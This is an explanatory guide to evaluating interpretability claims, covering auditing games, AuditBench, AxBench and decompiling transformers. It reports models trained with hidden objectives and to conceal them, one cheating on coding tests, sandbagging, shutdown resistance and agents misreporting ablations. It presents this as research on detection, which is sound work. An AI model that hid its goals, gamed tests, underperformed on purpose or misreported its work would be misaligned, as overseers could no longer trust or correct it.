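Shuffling the labels takes less compute than retraining a model. The tester gives each feature the description of another one and repeats the grading. If the original descriptions score 0.85 and the shuffled ones 0.75, most of the apparent success comes from descriptions so broad that they fit almost any passage. One feature in a randomised Pythia model was active on the fragment "lat", as in "latimes", and the explainer's description began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". A harder version of the test swaps descriptions only between similar features, such as two that concern money.

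The grading formula may also be too lenient. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests formulas by corrupting the labels that say which inputs contain a concept. The extra-labels test also marks random inputs as examples, which imitates a description that is too general. The missing-labels test removes the labels from some real examples, which imitates a description that is too narrow. Unless a formula's score falls in both tests, it can't be used to distinguish an accurate description from a sloppy one.

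Even a sound formula can give unstable results. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored roughly 250 features in each of two models while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. On their scale, 1 means each feature keeps its score, and values around 0 mean the scores are mostly noise.

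| What changed | Detection | Simulation | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording of the description | 0.82 and 0.93 | 0.86 and 0.93 | 0.24 and 0.27 |
| The language model that wrote it | 0.75 and 0.85 | 0.57 and 0.44 | 0.30 and 0.13 |
| The random sample of passages | 0.18 and 0.07 | −0.02 and −0.05 | 0.35 and 0.16 |
| The collection of texts | 0.15 and 0.41 | 0.03 and 0.16 | 0.08 and 0.02 |

In each cell, the first value is for Pythia (160 million parameters) and the second is for Apertus (8 billion). Together, these choices affected the scores more than the type of autoencoder did. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, which is a reason to give more weight to Heap and colleagues' detection results.

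Most of this instability is not visible in the average. Across four collections of text, the mean detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 while individual features changed rank. For detection and simulation, the ten best features in one sample of passages overlapped with the ten best in another about as often as expected by chance. The ten best features in a company's brochure may therefore have ranked highest by luck. The buyer should draw features at random from the complete list, including unlabeled ones, and have them scored on several samples.

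Part of the difference between text collections may be real, since a feature for web addresses might rarely activate on Wikipedia articles. But scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is weak. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the blogger testingthewaters asked which texts Goodfire used to support its recent claim that neurons are readable. The blogger argued that such results ought to hold on invented patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause odd behaviour, system prompts and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. These requests are sensible because people want interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The blogger also suggested checking whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone.

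Buyers should ask for the code and rerun at least some of these controls, especially if AI agents did the research. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) described agents that reported ablation studies although their code contained none. Tan's group is building another agent to catch such errors, but he said they do not yet know how to evaluate it either.

### Loss recovered, and what 95% can hide

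A company whose features pass these controls still has to show how much of the model they account for. The usual measure is loss recovered. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the explanation's version of them, for instance an autoencoder's reconstruction, and see how much worse the model predicts text. They compare the damage with that from removing the layer's activations altogether:

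loss recovered = (L removed − L substituted) / (L removed − L intact)

If the loss is 2.0 for the intact model, 10.0 with the layer removed and 2.4 with the explanation substituted, the result is

(10.0 − 2.4) / (10.0 − 2.0) = 7.6 / 8.0 = 95%

This figure makes the explanation sound more complete than it is, because removing a whole layer raises the loss so much that almost any substitute scores well by comparison. If the researchers had replaced the activations with their average instead of zero, and the loss had risen only to 4.0, the same explanation would have recovered (4.0 − 2.4) / (4.0 − 2.0), or 80%.

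The rise from 2.0 to 2.4 is easier to interpret than either percentage. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, the model now gives the correct next token about two-thirds of its former probability on average (a geometric average, e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67). The rise can also be large when measured in training compute. Suppose each doubling of training compute lowers the loss by 4% in this family of models. Getting from 2.4 to 2.0 then takes about four and a half doublings, so the model with the explanation inside it predicts text only as well as one trained with about a twentieth of the compute. The explanation may be missing abilities that the original model has and the weaker one lacks. A company can check the compute comparison by publishing the loss of its smaller models on the same text.

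Coverage can also look better than it is. The figure often refers to only one layer, and errors can accumulate when explanations replace many layers at once. The figure usually includes every feature, whether or not anyone understands it. If a company has labelled 5,000 of 16,000 features, it should repeat the calculation with only those 5,000 switched on to find the share recovered by the features someone understands.

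### What Anthropic's attribution graphs leave out

Anthropic's work on attribution graphs is a useful standard for how openly a company can state such gaps. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) draws these graphs using a trained replacement for the model's feed-forward blocks. Each feature in the replacement reads the running vector at one layer and helps to predict the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and its reconstruction error was still almost 22%.

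The 50% agreement mentioned earlier for an 18-layer model was measured on prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it may not hold for ordinary text. Error terms, the corrections that make the outputs match exactly on a single prompt, contain whatever the features miss, and nobody can interpret them.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure how much of each graph depends on error terms. In one example, features rather than error terms supplied 80% of the input to the graph's nodes, weighted by importance, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the prompt. Simplifying a graph makes it less complete. For another prompt, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to a more legible 55 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70.

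Error terms sometimes hide the part of the computation that researchers want to explain. Claude refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for software to steal passwords. The researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. An average coverage figure is least informative for unfamiliar text like this.

The graphs also treat the model's attention patterns as fixed and do not explain them. When asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Claude correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph attributed this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" and did not explain how the model had recognised the right year. Researchers had to investigate further to find features that mark the correct option. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature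 Interactions*, later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers tested it by suppressing features in the original, and the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence of one feature on another in the graph. But when they made the same change in both models, the results diverged increasingly over successive layers. They also usually chose the layer where an intervention had the largest effect, so their successful examples are weak evidence of how precise the graphs are.

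Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from among these successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They used their own judgement, not a formula, to decide which insights were satisfying. Still, buyers should ask every vendor for a similar estimate, because a set of successful examples is hard to interpret without one.

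Outsiders can now choose their own prompts instead of relying on Anthropic's, at least for other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws the graphs for popular models with public weights. Researchers from five organisations have since replicated and extended the work, as Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In the best-known result, the graph showed two main routes by which Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used features that work like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two routes produced 95.

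Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But the graph for the conversational version of the question contained the same estimating and table features as before, with no sign of carrying. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, through a separate process from the one by which it learned to do them.

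Interventions supported most of the graph. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last column while keeping its estimate of the size. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The table feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text with no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995 by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. Because the text is so different, this test is much stronger evidence than another example of addition would have been.

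Even here, the researchers first mislabelled the table feature because they relied on examples. They called it "the sum ends in 5" because a 5 tended to follow in the passages of ordinary text they read. They could correct such mistakes by plotting the feature's activation for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. This check isn't possible for features that concern refusals or medical advice, because nobody can list every case.

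## Testing whether the understanding helps anyone do something

Most customers buy interpretability for practical tasks, such as finding a fault, blocking harmful requests or changing how a model behaves. A good explanation should make some task of this kind easier. A tester can check this by comparing how well people do the task when they have the explanation with how well others do it without, even if nobody could list every case of the behaviour.

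### How to set up a fair comparison

The task should be possible to describe without mentioning interpretability. For example, it could be "find the emails in which the model wrongly refused a refund" rather than "find the feature for refunds". Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind adopted this rule in 2025 because a tool that works should let people do something they could not easily do before.

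The tester then divides the auditors at random into two groups. One gets the interpretability tool, and the other gets the best ordinary methods, such as prompting, a plain probe or a search through logs. Both groups have the same budget of time, money and computing power, and they work on cases that neither they nor the vendor has seen. The person who marks the answers doesn't know which group wrote them.

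Testers can easily forget to compare methods that use equal resources. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda in July 2025, Nanda's team used 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing power as training GPT-3 took to make sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Anyone can now download these autoencoders for free, but a company with a private model would need new ones. A probe, by contrast, takes very little computing power to train or run.

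A tool can also seem better than the alternatives because its makers tried many versions and reported the best. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, guarded against this with a method they call the "quiver of arrows". They trained classifiers on a model's activations in five ordinary ways, chose the one that did best on validation data, and measured its performance on separate test data. Then they added classifiers built on autoencoder features to the options and repeated the procedure. If the new option is valuable, the test score should rise.

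Across 113 datasets, it fell slightly. The practitioner picked an autoencoder classifier for 14 of them. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected the autoencoders to help most when training examples were scarce, when one class was much rarer than the other or when some labels were wrong, but on average there was no meaningful gain in any of these conditions. (For wrong labels, they compared two classifiers directly, because the validation data would have been wrong too.)

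### Anthropic's auditing game

The best-known test of interpretability on a practical task is a game that Anthropic ran in early 2025. Its researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams tried to discover it.

The objective involved reward models, networks that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers wrote documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They trained the model on these documents, then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and hide the reason. To win, a team had to work out that the model was doing whatever the documents said reward models would score highly.

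Three teams could inspect the model's internals and search its training data, and all three won. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read the answers, and it lost. We can't tell which kind of access made the difference, because the winning teams had both, although Wiblin credits the teams that had sparse autoencoders in a summary of the game. Four teams is also a very small sample. If access had been irrelevant and one team was bound to lose, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

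Unlike people, AI agents can play the same game repeatedly without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from 2025, describes an agent that won 13% of the time, or 42% when many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Both interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning.

The interpretability tool may have been a way of searching the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the model's training data, which included the fake study, but failed with one trained on other text. The paper concludes that the earlier successes "crucially relied on training data access". This matters to customers because developers of commercial models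 seldom let outsiders search their training data.

### Winning without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then replayed the game with a new tool, a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two modified copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions.

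Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with this tool won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents with other tools won less than 3%. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the tool on the answer and read a description that mentioned known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not help. They had features for individual biases, such as the one about chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them.

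This is the clearest evidence so far that reading a model's activations can reveal a hidden objective that questioning misses. But the agents lost at least 85% of the time, and the researchers had advantages that an ordinary auditor would lack. They applied the tool at the layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the descriptions included individual biases but not reward models. They also changed the marking rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the old rules gave it too little weight. The change may be fair, but it favours the new tool. When the agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, searching worked well and the tool added nothing.

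A small test on a public model gives some support to ordinary sparse autoencoders. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to have the same hidden objective. Simple questioning techniques failed to expose it, but a feature from a general-purpose autoencoder was active whenever the model acted on one of several biases, including adding unnecessary decimal places and recommending films. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and in the original Llama model the same feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms. They did not run an auditing game, so it is unclear whether an auditor who found this feature would have understood it.

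### AuditBench: internal tools against better questions

One hidden objective in one model is a narrow test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to audit. They took 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained each into a Llama model, either with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method.

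An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set, and submitted ten guesses each time. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The three best tools did not look inside the model. They used a second language model to write many varied openings, had the audited model continue them, and returned the results to the agent. The most successful, at 58.0%, dropped the usual chat format and let the model continue plain text. The second, at 53.2%, had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The third, at 51.6%, supplied the first words of the model's answer.

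The five tools that used the model's internals included sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. On the easiest group of models, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but having the model continue plain text reached 86.6%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the internal tools averaged almost four percentage points lower than ordinary chat. One kind of steering, meant to make the models more honest, lowered the overall rate to 22.3% because models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued false leads.

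An autoencoder clearly helped in a few cases. Using chat, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts. Using the autoencoder, which showed features for regulation and criticism of government, it found the bias in eight. It did better still with two of the questioning tools, finding the bias in 15 attempts with each.

An auditor can also miss a fault when an internal tool supplies the right evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code to fit the tests. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A company that shows its features are accurate has therefore not shown that they will help auditors find more faults.

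AuditBench doesn't meet the condition that methods get equal resources. The agent's limit of 25,000 tokens excluded its tools' output, so the second language model's work didn't count toward it. The internal tools also take resources to run, and it is hard to guess how equal resources would have changed the ranking. The behaviours trained into the models may also be easier to find than real ones, because narrow training of this kind leaves clear traces. Still, internal methods have not generally beaten good questioning so far. AuditBench did not test the natural language autoencoder.

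An auditing tool must also avoid flagging harmless models. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* describes a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute to test whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. One team prepared five models, of which two were sandbagging and three were harmless decoys. The other team classified one of the five correctly using questioning techniques and probes for deception, and two after it got permission to train the models further. Calling all five harmless would have classified three correctly. The institute found probes and sparse autoencoders useful for identifying sandbagging, but fragile and easily confused.

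### AxBench: steering a model and detecting concepts

Unlike auditors, who search for something unknown, customers often know exactly what they want to detect or change, and the ordinary methods are strong at this. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from the labels of existing autoencoder features, so each had a supposedly matching feature.

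In the steering test, each method had to make the model bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer to an unrelated request. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero, so a fluent answer that keeps mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the request gets zero. An answer with points of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5.

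In the detection test, each method had to distinguish texts that contained the concept from texts that did not. Some of the texts without the concept used a related word in a different sense. As in the tests of feature descriptions, an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| ReFT-r1, trained on both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
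| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Plain probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | Not applicable | 0.914 |

Difference in means, about the simplest way to find a direction, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It beat the autoencoders on both tests, and prompting beat every other method on steering. An answer scores at least 1 unless it gets a zero, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one in six answers steered with an autoencoder feature avoided a zero.

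Bad feature labels explain part of this. When Wu and colleagues ignored those labels and chose the feature that best separated some labelled examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. The new detection score is hardly better than the score from counting words, which does not involve the model's activations. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply to AxBench, reports that features steer much better when researchers use labelled datasets to help label them, but still not as well as prompting.

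The plain probe was nearly the best method for detection but one of the worst for steering, so a company that has demonstrated accurate detection should not advertise control on that basis.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues tested whether classifiers could recognise that a user wants help with something harmful, a task developers care about. They trained the classifiers on the activations of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model, using 4,046 prompts, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources.

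The test prompts included kinds of jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training examples. They also included requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. Smith and colleagues hoped that a classifier using only a few autoencoder features would not rely on accidental patterns in the training data and so would work better on unfamiliar prompts.

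Classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse on unfamiliar prompts than a plain probe on the full activations. The plain probe was almost perfect, even on those prompts, with 99.9% accuracy according to Wiblin's summary. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

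Part of the explanation is that the autoencoder loses information. A plain probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one trained on the original activations. The model may also have no single concept of harmful intent, and the probe may combine many weaker clues. In that case, the probe is an excellent detector even though its direction does not correspond to any one thing in the model.

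The autoencoders helped in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as how often they ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before the comparison, which probably made the plain probe look better. Smith and colleagues think they could have found the same problems without autoencoders, given more time. Kantamneni and colleagues did find similar problems with simpler methods.

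After these and similar results, the DeepMind team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as one tool among several.

### Should research have to prove itself on tasks?

Nanda, who leads that team, now thinks the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability, completely reverse-engineering a model, is probably dead. He told Wiblin that he had gone from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He argues that models are too complicated for anyone to guarantee that one is not deceptive, but that partial understanding can still help people test and monitor them.

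On this view, measurable tasks are the natural test, and the simplest method is worth trying first. When another group reported that some models resisted being shut down, Nanda's colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan read the models' written reasoning, which suggested that they were trying to finish the maths problems they had been given. He changed the prompt to say that allowing a shutdown mattered more, and the resistance disappeared. The team stopped there, without using any tools to examine the model's internals.

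Other researchers think it is worth pursuing aims that such tests can't yet measure. Even Kantamneni and his co-authors, in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, call it reasonable to keep working on a more ambitious kind of autoencoder, as long as nobody takes this to mean that the current ones are great. There are three main arguments for patience.

A young method will usually perform worse than mature ones. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier written debate between Nanda and more sceptical researchers, one sceptic accepts subsidising the research before it is competitive, as a government might support a new industry, as long as someone eventually makes the comparison. It is hard to decide how long to wait, because researchers can always blame their failures on an unsolved technical problem, such as superposition.

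Another argument is that the usual tasks are the wrong ones. Prompting and probes work when someone can already name the concept. *Position* (2025) accepts that sparse autoencoders do worse than these methods at detecting and steering known concepts, and proposes using them to generate hypotheses about unknown ones instead. This is a good reason to change the task, but autoencoders should still be compared with other methods on the new one. They also gave little benefit on AuditBench, which tests discovery.

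The strongest argument concerns safety. Suppose a model has a hidden trigger that it cannot describe in words. Questioning the model might never reveal it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their own tool might miss it too, although mechanistic methods could detect it. A complete account of the model would show whether it has such a trigger, but a test on behaviours that questioning can already reveal would miss this advantage.

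A central disagreement in the debate is how complete the explanation would have to be. A sceptic estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's improvement over a very crude predictor would only match GPT-3.5, and might miss whatever makes GPT-4 dangerous. The other side replied that the important differences probably lie in a few crucial places, so an explanation could be useful without covering nearly everything. But both sides expected that ruling out deception altogether would require meeting an extremely high standard, and no published explanation of a large language model comes close to it.

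It seems reasonable to fund research because of what it might achieve in ten years, but customers buy a product for what it does now. A vendor that responds to a failed comparison by citing the long-term promise of reverse engineering is asking its customers to pay for research.

### Why a useful tool may not have found a mechanism

Even a clear win on a task doesn't show how the tool works. A router can save money without explaining any model, and counting words detects concepts well without looking inside one. The natural language autoencoder reads real activations, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it a black box and "non-mechanistic". Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence in its output, and some of those sentences are false. In one case, the tool described phrases that weren't in the text.

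The tool was still useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of the language it answered in, so the researchers looked for, and found, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. These examples confirmed the hypothesis, so in this case it didn't matter much how the tool had produced that hypothesis.

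An intervention can also work for a different reason than its makers suppose. Nanda gives the example of a well-known method for editing facts, which made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model even gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower, so it looked as if the researchers had found the stored fact and replaced it. But after an irrelevant remark about loving the Eiffel Tower, the edited model also said that Barack Obama was born in Rome. Nanda's explanation is that the edit added a very strong signal for Rome that drowned out the old fact. If someone used the same approach to remove knowledge of how to make a weapon, an attacker might still be able to recover that knowledge.

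A company with a useful tool still needs the tests of causal faithfulness described earlier to show that the tool has found a mechanism. An explanation can also pass those tests without helping anyone. Researchers have good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a memorised last digit, but knowing this doesn't help someone who only needs the sum. It could help someone who has to check the model's arithmetic. If the estimate is wrong but the last digit is right, the answer should be off by a multiple of ten, and checking only the last digit would miss the error.

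## What a successful conversion into a readable program looks like

A company that promises to turn a language model into code, as Martian hopes to do, is making the strongest claim ranked earlier, that it has an equivalent readable program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) has probably come closest, recovering short programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way. It is a good standard for comparison because it reports how closely each program matched its model and which models it could not convert.

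### A programming language shaped like a transformer

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a small programming language from 2021 whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. As *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) explains, a RASP program starts with two sequences, the tokens of the input and their positions. Huang and colleagues use their own dialect, which has four main operations:

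- *select* scores how strongly each token should draw on each earlier one, as queries and keys do in an attention head;
- *aggregate* turns those scores into weights and takes a weighted average over the text so far;
- an *element-wise operation* applies a function to each token separately, as a feed-forward block does;
- *project* turns the result into scores for the possible next tokens.

Each entry of a variable in the recovered programs stands for a particular token or position, unlike the entries of a transformer's running vector, which usually mean nothing on their own. A reader can therefore see, for instance, what share of the text so far is the letter *a*.

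### Exact translation, then pruning

The running vector is a sum of contributions, so one can follow each contribution separately from the input through any sequence of heads. Huang and colleagues turn each of these paths into a variable. They proved that the resulting program gives exactly the same outputs as the model, provided that a fixed linear operation could do the job of layer normalisation, the rescaling step in each layer. This step normally divides a vector by its own standard deviation, which differs from input to input.

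This translation is exact but unreadable. A model with one layer of four heads becomes a 56-line program, and a model with four such layers becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines. The researchers' formula gives about 6 × 10³² lines for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads.

The researchers then prune the program. They attach a gate to each connection and train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the output probabilities close to the original's. A constant replaces whatever a closed gate removes. They prune whole connections between heads and feed-forward blocks before unfolding what is left into paths, so they never write out the full program. Finally, they try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with named operations, such as "same token" or "previous position".

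A program counts as a success if its match accuracy is at least 90%, where match accuracy is the share of inputs on which it makes the same prediction as the model at every scored position. One wrong token makes the whole input a mismatch. For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, the 56-line and 16-million-line programs both shrank to the same three-line method, which counts the letters and outputs the most common one.

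### One recovered program, line by line

Another model, with one layer and two heads, learned to process strings of opening brackets (*a*) and closing brackets (*b*) nested at most four deep. After each symbol, it must output every legal next symbol, which can include *a*, *b* and the end of the string. The program recovered from the model has four lines.

1. `a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)`. The empty list means that there are no selection scores, so all the tokens so far get equal weight. Their average gives the share of each symbol, including a marker that opens every string. After the marker and *a*, *a*, *b*, the shares are ¼ for the marker, ½ for *a* and ¼ for *b*.
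2. `new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)`. A function turns the shares into scores. The score for *a* is positive if the share of *a* minus the share of *b* is less than four times the marker's share. The score for *b* is positive if there are more *a*s than *b*s, and the score for the end is positive if the numbers are equal.
3. `logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))`. Each score goes unchanged to the symbol it belongs to.
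4. `prediction = sigmoid(logits1)`. Each score becomes a number between 0 and 1, and anything above a half means that the symbol is allowed.

The marker lets the model count although it computes only averages. The marker occurs once, so its share of *n* tokens is 1/*n*. Multiplying the rule for *a* by *n* therefore gives "the number of *a*s minus the number of *b*s is less than 4". In the example, ½ − ¼ is less than 4 × ¼, so the rule allows another *a*. After four *a*s in a row, the share of *a* is 4/5 and the limit is 4 × 1/5, which is also 4/5, so the rule doesn't allow another *a*.

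The program matched the model on 99% of test inputs. Its second line is harder to understand than the others because it contains a learned function that the researchers found no named function to replace. They worked out its rule from its outputs on sample inputs. Someone could complete the check by testing every case, since legal strings of up to 150 brackets produce fewer than 400 different sets of shares.

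Most of the published programs contain something similar. Named operations replaced 34% of the *select* steps, 30% of the *project* steps and 19% of the element-wise steps. The rest are learned functions or tables of numbers that a person still has to interpret, though the tables have labeled rows and columns. Simplifying also lowered the match accuracy of two programs to 80% and 86%, below the researchers' own threshold.

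Some of the results confirm what others had found by hand. For example, the software automatically found the program for copying a list without repeats, which is the same two-step method that continues the pattern ABABA.

### How often a short program emerged

Huang and colleagues trained models on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and addition, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. Each model had one, two or four layers and learned a single task from inputs of up to 50 tokens. For each task, they kept the model that worked best on inputs of up to 150 tokens.

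Huang and colleagues recovered programs for 17 of the 28 tasks, eight of the algorithmic ones and nine of the languages. All 17 models also worked on the longer inputs. The method failed on all six tasks where even the best model did not work on the longer inputs, including binary addition and deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s. They had expected this because earlier theory suggests that a transformer works on longer inputs when a short RASP program exists for the task. They regard the failures as a discovery about the models rather than a fault in the method.

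This is only partly convincing. Five of the language models handled the longer inputs, but the method produced no program for them because it could not make their layer normalisation linear. One of them had learned brackets nested at most three deep, although the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve. When the method fails, we can't tell whether the model has no short program or the method has missed it, and the researchers accept that the method can miss one.

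They also looked at six models that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but poor on longer ones. When they searched for programs that had to match the models only on the short inputs, they found one for three of the models but not for the other three. A model can therefore be right nearly every time even if this method can't express how it works in a short program.

Retraining changes the results too. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, the researchers trained ten models from different random starting points, and they could decompile 56 of the 80. They succeeded with all ten models trained to find the most frequent letter, but with only one of the ten trained to count from one number to another. The ten letter-finding models had seven different sets of connections after pruning, but all decompiled to the same program. This is encouraging because circuit searches often return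 different circuits for what may be one mechanism. The results for copying a list backwards were less consistent, with nine models giving four different programs.

One model learned to copy lists in which no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice, and its method changed during training. At step 3,300, it matched the two symbols of a pair separately, using only attention heads. The finished model was about equally accurate, but it first combined three symbols in a feed-forward block. A recovered program therefore describes only one version of the model.

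### Planting a known program

Nobody has the correct program for an ordinary trained model, so a recovered program can't be compared with it. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, avoids this problem by turning a human-written RASP program into transformer weights that carry it out. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, it encodes the program's selections as attention matrices and turns functions with a limited number of inputs into lookup tables. A tester can then apply an interpretability method to the weights and check the result against the source code.

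Compiled models are tidier than ordinarily trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that their attention is all-or-nothing and that they often have more layers than they need. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of 86 programs with matching transformers, makes the test more realistic because the transformers' weights resemble those produced by ordinary training. Testers who need more programs can generate them with the procedure in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), which picks RASP operations at random and connects them until only one output remains.

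A buyer could test a company that claims to decompile transformers by compiling a program the company has never seen into a transformer and asking the company to recover the program. The test is easy, so failing it would be strong evidence against the claim. Passing it would be little evidence that the company can decompile commercial models, because a trained transformer may not use the program that a person would write. "Thinking Like Transformers", which introduced RASP, compared hand-written RASP programs with transformers trained on the same tasks. The attention patterns agreed to varying degrees, and for reversing a string they agreed only in part.

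### Models that developers train to be readable

In 2023, Friedman and colleagues constrained transformers during training so that they could convert the finished weights into readable code, as *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes. Each variable had to take one of a fixed set of values, and attention had to be all-or-nothing. The conversion is reliable because these transformers can only learn programs, but it doesn't help with a model already trained without the constraints.

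Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI later tried a looser constraint in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They kept a design close to GPT-2 but forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. The circuits for these tasks were on average about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

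One circuit needs only nine connections to select a single or double quotation mark at the end of a string. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

A circuit for closing nested lists provided a harder test. Like the bracket program above, it averages the opening brackets over the text so far, but it compares the average with a fixed threshold rather than with the share of a start marker. If this explanation is right, the average should shrink in a long list, and the model should close one bracket where two are needed. When Gao and colleagues tried long lists, the model made this new kind of error, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

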